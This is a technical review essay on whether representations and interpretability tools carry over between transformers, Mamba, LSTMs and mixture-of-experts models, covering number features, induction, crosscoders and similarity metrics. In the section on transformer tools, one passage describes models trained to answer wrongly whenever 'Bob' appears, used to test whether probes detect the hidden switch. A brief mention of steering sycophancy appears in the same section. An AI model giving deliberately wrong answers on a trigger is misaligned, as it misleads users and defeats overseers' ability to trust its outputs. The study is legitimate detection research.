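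Mamba and transformers don't necessarily agree in the residual stream, since the difference in overall shape appears there too. Probes and sparse autoencoders usually operate on the stream, so agreement there may be enough for someone who only wants to reuse those tools on Mamba. The induction experiments are more informative about the broader claim that the two designs work alike inside, because they follow information between tokens. In those experiments, the two designs used a similar method with different steps.

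A stricter test would give the two models different tokenizers or different training text and measure how many of the complex features still matched. Another would use a recurrent network with no residual stream.

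## What do recurrent networks show?

The classic LSTM is a recurrent network with no residual stream, and it was once the standard architecture for language models, as the transformer is now. *xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues) calls LSTMs the first large language models. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) says transformers replaced recurrent networks because they handle connections between distant words well and train in parallel.

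Neither reason has much to do with how a network represents numbers or months, so the LSTM is a useful test. If transformers and Mamba share a property, the cause could be the training text or the residual stream, but these two explanations predict different results for an LSTM. The LSTM was also invented long before residual connections became standard, so it can't have acquired a property by adopting them.

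If an LSTM has the property, that is strong evidence that the property extends beyond modern designs. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the LSTM could lack a component the property depends on, or it could just be a worse language model.

### Every model has a period of ten

In their study of numbers, Fu and colleagues found the Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and in four language models that replace most or all of the attention layers (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear). They also found the spikes in two sets of word embeddings, GloVe and FastText, and in an LSTM they trained.

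The raw frequencies of numbers in text have the same spikes because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 207. The team also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to these frequencies. The numbers were then unrelated to the words around them, but the spikes remained.

Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution and write that GPT, Mamba, LSTM and word2vec share no architectural ancestry "worth speaking of". That is wrong about GPT and Mamba, which both have a residual stream and normalization, but it is fair about the LSTM and word2vec, so shared ancestry can't explain the spikes. However, even a table of counts has the spikes, so they are not very interesting evidence about what networks learn.

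### Why a spike does not make the last digit readable

The proof that a spike at period $T$ doesn't guarantee readable remainders rests on an example in which each number $n$ gets a "vector" with only one coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor.$$

For $T = 10$, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the rest of the number, so 347 is at $7A + 34B$.

With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 all fall between 35 and 38 on the line, and those that end in 8 start at 40. Each last digit has its own stretch of the line, so a linear probe can identify the last digit of every number correctly.

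If $B = 50$, then 347 sits at 1,735, 348 at 1,740 and 357 at 1,785. The numbers are now in counting order, so their last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten intervals. All ten digits are about equally common within a long interval, so the probe gets about a tenth of the numbers right, and at most 109 out of 1,000.

The spike is equally strong in both cases. Its strength, $\Phi_T$, is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, and for $N$ numbers

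$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \text{variance between the average vectors of the } T \text{ groups}.$$

Here the groups are the ten last digits, and the average position for last digit $r$ is $5r + 49.5B$. Changing $B$ moves all ten averages by the same amount, so the variance between them stays the same. The spread within each group changes, but that doesn't affect the spike.

A linear probe works only if there is a direction along which the group averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. In the LSTM, the highest ratio of separation to spread was 0.29, roughly a hundredth of the transformer's, even though the LSTM had the larger spike.

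### Which networks make the last digit readable

Fu and colleagues trained all their language models on the same 9.4 billion tokens of educational web text. The scores below are Cohen's kappa for the last digit. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates.

| Network | Residual connections? | Kappa with Muon | Kappa with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 0.85 | 0.72 |
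| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | No | Not tested | 0.02 |

The often-quoted scores of 0.85 and 0.78 come from networks trained with Muon, but the team trained the LSTM only with AdamW. It is fairer to compare the LSTM's 0.02 with the other scores in the last column, and the gap there is still very large.

The optimizer also changes which of the three successful designs comes first. It is the transformer with Muon and Mamba-2 with AdamW. Switching optimizers moved the transformer's score by 0.13, more than the largest difference between architectures other than the LSTM in either column. So these results are no reason to think attention is especially good or bad at representing numbers.

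Two older methods scored in between. On the same text, word2vec reached 0.29 and PPMI, a table of how much more often words occur together than they would by chance, reached 0.27. Neither has residual connections, so a model can make the last digit partly readable without them.

To find out where the information comes from, the team changed the training data or restricted what the transformer could see. (The full transformer here is the one trained with Muon.)

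| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| At most 8 numbers within reach of each other | 0.77 |
| At most 64 tokens of context | 0.72 |
| Only one number within reach at a time | 0.45 |
| At most 2 tokens of context | 0.41 |
| Sequences of numbers moved to unrelated texts | 0.29 |
| Every number replaced at random | Chance |

The spikes survived all these changes. The last digit became readable only when the network could learn from the words and numbers that occur near each number, and no single source of information was enough to reach the full score. Random replacement leaves only the frequencies. The LSTM was trained on the original text, but its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw frequencies, and its probe score was about the same as with random replacement.

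A transformer can also fail. The team trained some transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into chunks of three digits. To add 123,456 and 100,789, for example, the network must add 456 and 789 to get 1,245, write 245 and carry 1. Each chunk of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Since 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, training favors vectors from which the remainders for those divisors can be read. Kappa was close to 1 for all three divisors.

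When the numbers had at most three digits, each was a single token and the sums never wrapped around. Kappa stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random seed, even though all the runs used the same architecture. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to add numbers it had not seen in training, and another never did.

The result also depends on the number base. Networks that learned addition in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable instead, while those that learned it in base 16 did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15 are products of different primes, while 16 is a power of 2.

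So a claim about readable digits has to specify the data and the tokenizer as well as the architecture. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues call the number vectors of different large language model families "almost perfectly universal" and find them broadly interchangeable. That may well be true of the families people use, but the LSTM and the addition experiments show that it isn't true of every network that learns from numbers.

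### Adding residual connections to the LSTM

The most informative experiment changed only one part of the LSTM, adding residual connections between its 12 layers before training it again. Kappa rose from 0.09 to 0.85 for even versus odd numbers, and from 0.02 to 0.39 for the last digit. The spread within groups also became less lopsided, as the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any direction fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

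The LSTM already had something like a residual connection through time, because each cell state combines part of the previous state with new material. The plain version lacked a similar path through depth. Each layer's output replaced its input, so information about the current token had to pass through every layer's gates to reach the output.

It is unclear why this affects the number vectors so strongly, and the team offers no detailed explanation. A longer path makes it harder for training to adjust the vectors at the input. But all four networks also use the same vectors at the output to score possible next tokens, so even in the plain LSTM the vectors receive a direct training signal.

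The residual connection may produce the agreement. The transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have residual connections, the plain LSTM doesn't, and adding them to the LSTM recovers much of the missing structure. If so, the three successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the relevant part of each design came from the same source. The LSTM's remaining gap could come from its lack of other parts the three models share, such as normalization.

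Alternatively, the plain LSTM may have been badly trained. Residual connections help deep networks train, so adding them could have improved the LSTM in general, with readable digits as a side effect. The experiment can't rule this out, because it changes both the component and, probably, the quality of training.

To separate the two readings, we would compare networks that predict text equally well. Fu and colleagues matched the training text, number of tokens, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but not the loss, and they don't report in their comparison how well each network predicted text. They describe the runs as "holding data and compute constant", but the LSTM had about half as many weights outside its token embeddings as the transformer, so it did less computation on the same number of tokens.

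Their conclusion that the failure is due to architecture rather than capacity doesn't follow from a 4-layer LSTM doing no better than the 12-layer one. If the 12-layer LSTM was too small, a smaller one should fail too. A larger LSTM would have been the right test.

In 2016, engineers building Google's translation system found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections. People therefore already knew that a plain 12-layer LSTM was hard to train. But four layers should have been manageable, and the 4-layer LSTM still scored 0.02 for the last digit, so depth alone probably isn't the explanation.

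Word2vec is the best evidence that the LSTM was poorly trained. Word2vec is a much simpler model trained on the same text, but the last digit was far easier to read from it than from the LSTM. An LSTM should be able to learn at least as much about which words occur near which numbers. If it learned little beyond how common each number is, something probably went wrong in training, perhaps because of the learning rate or the lack of normalization.

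Transformers can also score low because of their size or training rather than a missing component. Readability rose smoothly during training, so the transformer would have scored lower if training had stopped early. The team probed eight pretrained models for remainders after division by 3, which are harder to read than last digits. GPT-2 scored no better than chance, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.34 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.998, though all three are transformers with residual connections.

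Poor training probably explains at least part of the LSTM's failure, although we can't tell how much from the experiment. Both readings could be right if residual connections help mainly by making the network trainable. The agreement among modern designs would then still depend on a shared component, but another component that made training equally easy might produce the same agreement.

One test that needs little compute would compare the plain LSTM with a copy of the transformer saved earlier in training, when it had the same loss as the LSTM. If the last digit was already readable in that copy, a generally higher loss could not explain the LSTM's failure. Suitable copies may already exist, since the model card for one of the altered transformers, Hugging Face's *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, lists copies saved from 200 million tokens onward. A test that needs more compute would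 add normalization to the plain LSTM, tune its learning rate and train it until it matched the residual version.

The LSTM variant that Danieli and colleagues trained at 7 billion parameters would be worth probing too, because it predicts text slightly better than a comparable transformer. If its last digits were readable, that would show that nonlinear recurrence is compatible with the property. But the network has gated residual layers, so probing it couldn't show whether a competent network needs those layers.

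### Recurrent networks that all solve the task

An older study handled unequal training much better, though on far smaller tasks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), covers four designs: a plain recurrent network, the LSTM, the GRU and another gated network called the UGRNN. The researchers combined these with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, which gave 96 configurations. They searched for good training settings for each configuration separately, then trained it with 30 random seeds. This produced 2,880 networks per task, almost all with low error.

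In one task, a network receives three streams of occasional pulses, each +1 or −1, and has to report the most recent pulse in each stream, so it must remember which of eight possible combinations is current.

The team first compared the networks' internal geometry using SVCCA. This method keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in each network's activity, then finds the linear transformations that make two networks' activity correlate as strongly as possible. Like the CKA scores, the SVCCA scores clustered by architecture and activation function, even though all the networks did the same task well.

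They then looked at fixed points, which are states $h^*$ that the network stays in while its input is constant:

$$h^* \approx F(h^*, x^*),$$

where $F$ is the network's update rule and $x^*$ is the constant input. A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. The networks typically had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered pulses, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Between them were unstable fixed points, from which small pushes sent the network toward one corner or another. The team turned this structure into a graph showing which fixed points lead to which others. The graphs were much more alike across designs than the geometry was.

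Some of this agreement is expected of any networks that can do the task. A network that can remember eight combinations for as long as necessary needs eight states it can stay in. The routes between these states could vary more, so agreement on the routes is more informative.

The method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the team discarded those with an unusual number, which made up less than 10 percent of the population. Discarding them raised the agreement, because their structure differed most clearly from the rest, though the effect can't be large.

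The other tasks gave similar but less tidy results. In one, the networks turned a constant input into a sine wave whose frequency depended on that input. Each network had a single fixed point per frequency, with a slightly unstable oscillation around it. The LSTM with one of the activation functions didn't train properly, so the team left it out. In the last task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. They all used essentially the same strategy, but the plain recurrent network kept the running total along one direction, while the gated networks spread it over many. The fixed-point structure in this task also clustered by activation function, though not strongly by architecture.

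The plain recurrent network has no gates, so its agreement with the LSTM is better evidence of universality than agreement between two gated designs. But all four designs are recurrent, and the comparison of fixed points doesn't extend directly to transformers, which have no single recurrent state. Remembering three pulses is also very different from processing ordinary text, where it is much less clear what structure a task requires.

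SVCCA scores could also be high for untrained networks. In the task with two noisy inputs, a trained network sometimes scored as more similar to an untrained network than to a trained network with a different activation function. A low score between two architectures therefore doesn't show that they solve a task differently.

### Tools made for transformers

Practical tests on newer recurrent networks have been fairly encouraging. Paulo and colleagues applied three tools developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. They define a recurrent network as any design that generates text with constant memory and in linear time, which includes both models. They didn't test a classic LSTM.

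The first tool, steering, changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its residual stream. Researchers find the vector by averaging the activations for answers that show the behavior and subtracting the average for answers that don't. The team compared a Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model.

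Mamba and RWKV can also be steered through their recurrent states. Steering the state and the residual stream together had only slightly more effect than steering just one, probably because a change to the stream already alters the state.

The tuned lens reads a provisional prediction of the next token from each layer. Because of the residual stream, the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ is already a partial version of the final layer's vector, so a small trained adjustment, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, can turn it into a prediction. These predictions improved with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers.

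Paulo and colleagues write that the method, in concept, needs only residual blocks that normalize their input, which modern recurrent networks share with transformers. They aren't sure that it suits the original transformer, which normalized after each addition. A plain LSTM stack is an even worse fit because it has no running sum across layers. Researchers could still train a linear probe on each layer, but they would have less reason to expect a middle layer to contain a rough version of the output.

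To test the last tool, the team trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes to recognize correct answers to easy questions in prompts with "Alice", and tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob". The score was the chance that a probe ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. One standard type of probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A detector for noticing the switch from Alice to Bob scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84).

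These results are useful to anyone who wants to use the same tools on a new model. They are much weaker evidence that recurrent networks in general resemble transformers, because the newer designs reuse much of the transformer block.

| Design | Residual stream? | Normalizes each block's input? | Separate MLP? | How tokens exchange information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, modern form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attention |
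| RWKV | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a modified form | A recurrent form of linear attention |
| Mamba | Yes | Yes | No | Short convolution and state-space update |
| xLSTM | Yes | Yes | In some blocks | Revised LSTM cells, some with keys and queries |
| LSTM in the number study | No | No | No | Classic LSTM cells |

RWKV is essentially a transformer with its attention layers replaced. xLSTM, despite its name, also puts its cells inside residual blocks. It had the number spikes, but Fu and colleagues didn't include it among the eight pretrained models they probed for readable digits. All eight had residual streams and scored at least 0.99 for the last digit.

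Methods that trace how information moves between tokens have needed more adaptation. To make them work on Mamba, researchers had to rebuild them around its equations. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) derives new versions of two methods for explaining transformers, one of which combines attention weights across layers. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts a method that starts from the model's output and divides responsibility for it among the input tokens, keeping the total the same at each layer.

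Paulo and colleagues didn't test methods for finding circuits, which is where Mamba and transformers differed in the induction experiments. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed basic questions about Mamba and RWKV as open, including how their states store information and how to trace cause and effect from one state update to the next.

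## Do mixtures of experts count as independent evidence?

Mamba and the LSTM change how tokens exchange information, whereas a mixture of experts (MoE) usually changes only the MLP. Most large open models are now MoEs, so MoEs could add many names to a list of networks that share a property. How much evidence they add depends on what they keep from the ordinary "dense" transformer.

### How a token reaches its experts

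The router, usually a single matrix $W_r$, chooses among the parallel MLPs, called "experts". Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two for each token.

1. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by $W_r$ to get eight scores $h_i$. Say expert 3 scores 2, expert 6 scores 1 and the others score 0.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: $g_i = e^{h_i}/\sum_j e^{h_j}$. Expert 3 gets 0.46, expert 6 gets 0.17 and the others get 0.06 each.
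3. The layer keeps the top two experts and skips the rest. Some designs then rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.
4. Both chosen experts process $x$, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs: $y = 0.73\,E_3(x) + 0.27\,E_6(x)$. If the experts output (1, 0) and (0, 2), then $y$ is (0.73, 0.54). The layer adds this to the residual stream.

Each MoE layer has its own router, which may send the next token to different experts. Since six of a layer's eight experts are unused for a given token, the model can have far more weights without more computation per token. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a prominent way for companies to scale up their largest models economically.

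Without intervention, a router tends to send almost all tokens to a few experts. Engineers therefore often add a penalty to the loss, such as $\alpha N \sum_i f_i P_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is its average softmax weight and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With eight experts and one choice per token, the penalty is $\alpha$ for an even split and close to $8\alpha$ if every token goes to the same expert. So the way tokens are divided among experts partly reflects a rule that engineers imposed.

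### Which claims an MoE can test

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer keeps the attention layers, residual stream and normalization of a dense transformer, and usually has a similar tokenizer and training text. If a property comes from any of these, an MoE will have it for the same reason a dense transformer does, so finding it in an MoE shows only that it doesn't need a dense MLP.

Comparing a mixture of experts (MoE) with a dense transformer still helps test claims about MLPs, such as how neurons share features or how loss falls as a network grows. It is a very weak test of claims about induction, because both designs perform induction with the same kind of attention heads. Similarly, the periodic number features in DeepSeek-V3, an MoE, can't show that such features would form without a residual stream, because DeepSeek-V3 has one.

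A mismatch can be more informative. If an MoE lacks a property that a dense model has, and both were trained on the same data with similar compute, the property probably depends on the MLP's design.

### Packing features into experts

One such mismatch appears in small artificial networks. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained networks to compress 20 input features into a few numbers and rebuild them. The dense network had six hidden dimensions. The mixture of experts had three experts with two dimensions each and used one expert at a time. Apart from the router, both networks had the same number of weights.

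The dense network represented 10 features and the MoE represented 8. Both used superposition, meaning that they stored more features than they had dimensions, so some features overlapped. The team measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other has $D_i = 1$. Two features at opposite ends of the same dimension have 1/2 each. In both designs, these shares added up to roughly the total number of dimensions, so the two packed features equally efficiently.

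In a dense toy network, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly switch it from ignored to stored, or from having its own dimension to sharing one. But in the MoEs, these changes were mostly gradual, so a claim that networks switch abruptly between ways of storing features would hold for the dense toy networks but not for MoEs. This test used networks with only two or three features and matched the active weights, those that a single input uses, instead of the total.

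In larger versions of the first experiment, MoEs with more experts also had less superposition. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 released language models. They searched for neurons that detect any of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX code. Single neurons in MoE experts detected these concepts consistently better than single neurons in dense MLPs, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its weights.

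The team matched models by active weights, and by family where possible, but not by training data or compute. The method also favored MoEs because it kept the best score from any expert in any layer and counted only tokens the router sent to that expert.

The sparsest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts in each of 48 layers. Its best score is therefore the highest among more than 6,000 experts, compared with 48 MLPs in a dense model of the same depth. Each token goes to 8 of the 128 experts, so an average expert receives about 310 of the 5,000 sample tokens for a concept, and only a quarter of those are test cases. The best of thousands of scores, each based on about 80 tokens, will be high partly by luck. Luck would raise the best score most in sparser models, so it could also explain some of the trend.

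### Matching features between dense models and MoEs

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a five-layer dense transformer and a five-layer MoE from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The models had the same number of active weights, so they used roughly the same compute per token.

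The researchers then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer of both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two networks with a single list of features. Each feature has one strength for a given input but a separate direction in each network:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{dense}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{dense}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{MoE}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{MoE}}.$$

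If a feature matters to only one network, its direction in the other should be very short. The team counted a feature as shared if the shorter direction was at least 60 percent as long as the longer one. By this rule, 18,940 features were shared (82 percent), 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 910 to the MoE.

Many shared features pointed in unrelated directions in the two networks, and a few pointed in exactly opposite ones. The researchers concluded that an ordinary crosscoder overstates how much the networks share. But residual stream coordinates are arbitrary, so separately trained networks can have the same feature in different directions. To correct the supposed overstatement, the researchers forced some features to have the same direction in both networks, which is hard to justify when the networks have no common coordinates.

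There is also no comparison between two dense models with different random seeds. Two such models would have some unmatched features too, as the two Pythia models did in the study by Wang and colleagues. The figure of 82 percent suggests that the dense model and the MoE have a lot in common, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of the remaining 18 percent is due to the experts.

The researchers also describe the MoE's representations as more specialized. Yet the MoE's exclusive features fired more often than the shared features, while the dense model's exclusive features fired less often than the shared ones. A feature that fires on more inputs would normally count as less specialized.

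### Topics, tokens and tasks

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether the experts in OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b specialize by subject, with one for medicine and another for mathematics, for example. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They also sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

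An expert devoted to one topic should have all 20 features in one group. On average, the features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than expected by chance, but each one handles many unrelated things.

Herbst and colleagues also studied OLMoE but describe its experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert from 20 passages. Most of these descriptions let another model distinguish that expert's passages from other experts' passages quite well.

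The two studies' results probably differ because they are based on different tokens. Herbst and colleagues chose passages where the expert changed the residual stream the most. An expert could have its strongest effects on one task even if the router also sends it many other kinds of token.

They also found that experts look more specialized when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 groups than into 10, and took this as evidence that experts don't specialize in broad topics. But using finer groups almost always raises this kind of score, so it could also rise for an expert that specializes in a broad topic such as biology.

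Still, neither study supports the idea that most experts cover one broad topic. This may be because the router chooses experts separately for every token. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), routers that choose once for a whole input tend to group experts by topic.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that load balancing also contributes. If a training batch contains few topics, the load-balancing penalty forces the router to spread each topic over many experts. This explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches had 4 million tokens and presumably covered many topics.

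### Do scaling laws keep the same form?

The standard scaling law for dense transformers, known as the Chinchilla law, predicts the loss from the number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e.$$

The total number of weights isn't enough to predict how well an MoE will perform. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists other factors, including the number of active weights and the number of active experts. These factors interact, and increasing one doesn't always help, so scaling laws for dense models are a poor guide to designing an MoE.

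*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tests a formula with two more terms, where $S$ measures sparsity and is 0 for a dense model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} + \frac{j}{(1-S)^{\delta} N^{\gamma}} + e.$$

The researchers fitted the formula without the largest models and then predicted those models' losses very accurately, with typical errors between 0.0002 and 0.0037. However, the formula has ten adjustable constants instead of five, and they fitted it separately for each of four ways of splitting the experts.

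At any fixed sparsity, the formula is still a sum of powers of $N$ and $D$ plus a constant. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), under some conditions, adding experts mainly changes the constants and not the exponents. So the claim that loss falls along power laws extends fairly well to MoEs, but dense models and MoEs do not follow the same law with the same constants.

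### MoEs that start as dense models

Some MoEs start with weights from a dense transformer. In upcycling, engineers copy a trained model's MLP into every expert, add a router and continue training. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) explains that before this further training, the layer's output is the same as the original MLP's, whichever experts the router picks. In the earlier example, if experts 3 and 6 are both copies of the original MLP $E$, the output is $0.73\,E(x) + 0.27\,E(x) = E(x)$.

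Before the extra training, each layer of the MoE therefore gives the same output as the matching layer of the dense model it was built from. If the two models agree after that training, they still don't count as separate observations. The same is true of a transformer and the recurrent network it was converted into.

The study trained dense models and MoEs from scratch, along with upcycled MoEs, and compared their losses. The same three groups would be useful for a study of features. If the features of MoEs trained from scratch matched those of dense models about as well as the features of upcycled MoEs did, inherited weights would not be needed to explain the agreement.

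### What open-weight models are made of

*LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, describes 48 open models and variants released between July 2 and November 23, 2026. Thirty-eight are mixtures of experts (MoEs). Sixteen are hybrids that combine attention with linear recurrent or state-space layers, and 13 of those are also MoEs. All 48 use some attention. His *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 models, including some of the same ones, and only xLSTM 7B has no attention.

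Attention is a minority of the layers that mix information between tokens in the hybrids:

| Model (2026) | MoE? | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Share with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | Yes | None | 78 | 100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | 26% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | No | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 | 24% |
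| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 20% |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | Yes | 35 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 | 17% |

Despite its name, Kimi Delta Attention is a recurrent layer. Raschka explains in *Hybrid attention* that hybrid models keep some attention layers so they can still look up individual earlier tokens.

The 16 hybrids are less varied than they seem. Twelve use Gated DeltaNet or its refinement, Kimi Delta Attention, and the other four use versions of Mamba. Some also share weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ember-1 are both further-trained versions of Kimi K3, and BTL-3 adds a small set of weights to Qwen3.6-27B.

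Soofi S is a more useful comparison because its developers trained the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid MoE, from scratch on their own German and English data. This rules out inherited weights as the cause of any similarities between the two models and architecture as the cause of any differences.

Including MoEs and hybrids is important for a claim about architectures now in use, because a study of dense transformers alone would miss most current open models. They add less independent evidence for a claim about every architecture that can learn the task. They are mostly variations on one design, so the effective sample size grows much more slowly than the number of models. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka also remarks on how much DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still resemble GPT-2.

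The residual stream may be responsible for much of the agreement between designs, but a few recent models change it. Tencent's Hy4, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each have four residual streams instead of one. Training two otherwise identical models, one with a single stream and one with four, would test whether the agreement depends on having just one. The comparison could not show what happens without residual connections, because both models would still have them.

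## How much of the agreement comes from the way it is measured?

Much of the current interest in universality goes back to two experiments that Huh and colleagues published in 2024. Since then, other researchers have found that scores like theirs depend heavily on the number of inputs, the choice of layers and how the experimenter rescales the activations. Most of this work compares transformers with each other, but the same problems affect comparisons between architectures.

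### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues showed photographs of places to 78 vision models and measured how much each photograph's nearest neighbors overlapped between models. They grouped the models by average performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then averaged the overlap within each group. The most competent models resembled each other closely, much more so than the weak ones.

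"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared how vision models represent Wikipedia pictures with how language models represent the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it placed close together belonged to pictures that the vision models also placed close together, though the score for this overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, matched the language models best, but less well after further training on image classification.

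Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer suit a network that has to do many tasks. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. A large network could also fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favor simple solutions, which leaves fewer candidates.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world. A network there learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The best possible vectors satisfy

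$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. If pictures and text both record every event without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both, so a vision network and a language network arrange the events identically. The architecture plays no part, because the proof assumes that every network reaches the optimum.

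Sorting the vision models by competence is a form of selection that could produce the trend without any convergence. The models also differed in training objective and data. If many of the top models had the same kind of training, they would resemble each other for that reason. People chose the benchmark's tasks, so a network that is very good at something else would count as weak.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found no such trend with accuracy. For each of 162 vision models, they measured how similarly the model represents every pair in a set of about 22,000 object photographs. They split each model's table of similarities into 50 components and scored each component by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Across the 101 models they analyzed for ImageNet accuracy, a model's average score and its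 accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04).

The two results are compatible. Huh and colleagues compared models with others of similar competence, whereas Mahner and colleagues compared each model with all the rest. Strong models could resemble each other without being more typical of vision models in general.

### Wide and deep networks score higher

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Larger models usually have more numbers per layer and more layers, and both raise similarity scores even between unrelated networks.

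Suppose we pair each picture with a random caption. The two networks' activations should then have nothing in common, but their CKA is still above zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average for $n$ inputs:

$$\text{average CKA by chance} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n-1},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the effective numbers of directions along which each network's activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.05 if both networks use 50 directions and 0.39 if both use 400. For nearest-neighbor overlap with ten neighbors, the chance level stays at about 0.01 however wide the networks are.

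Deeper networks can appear to agree more just by chance. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. Even if every score were due to chance, the highest of 1,600 would usually be higher than the highest of 144.

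To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole analysis on mismatched data:

1. They compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. They shuffle one model's inputs, using the same shuffle for all its layers. They then recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. They repeat the shuffling many times (200 times in their tests on artificial data) and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the results exceed.
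4. They rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

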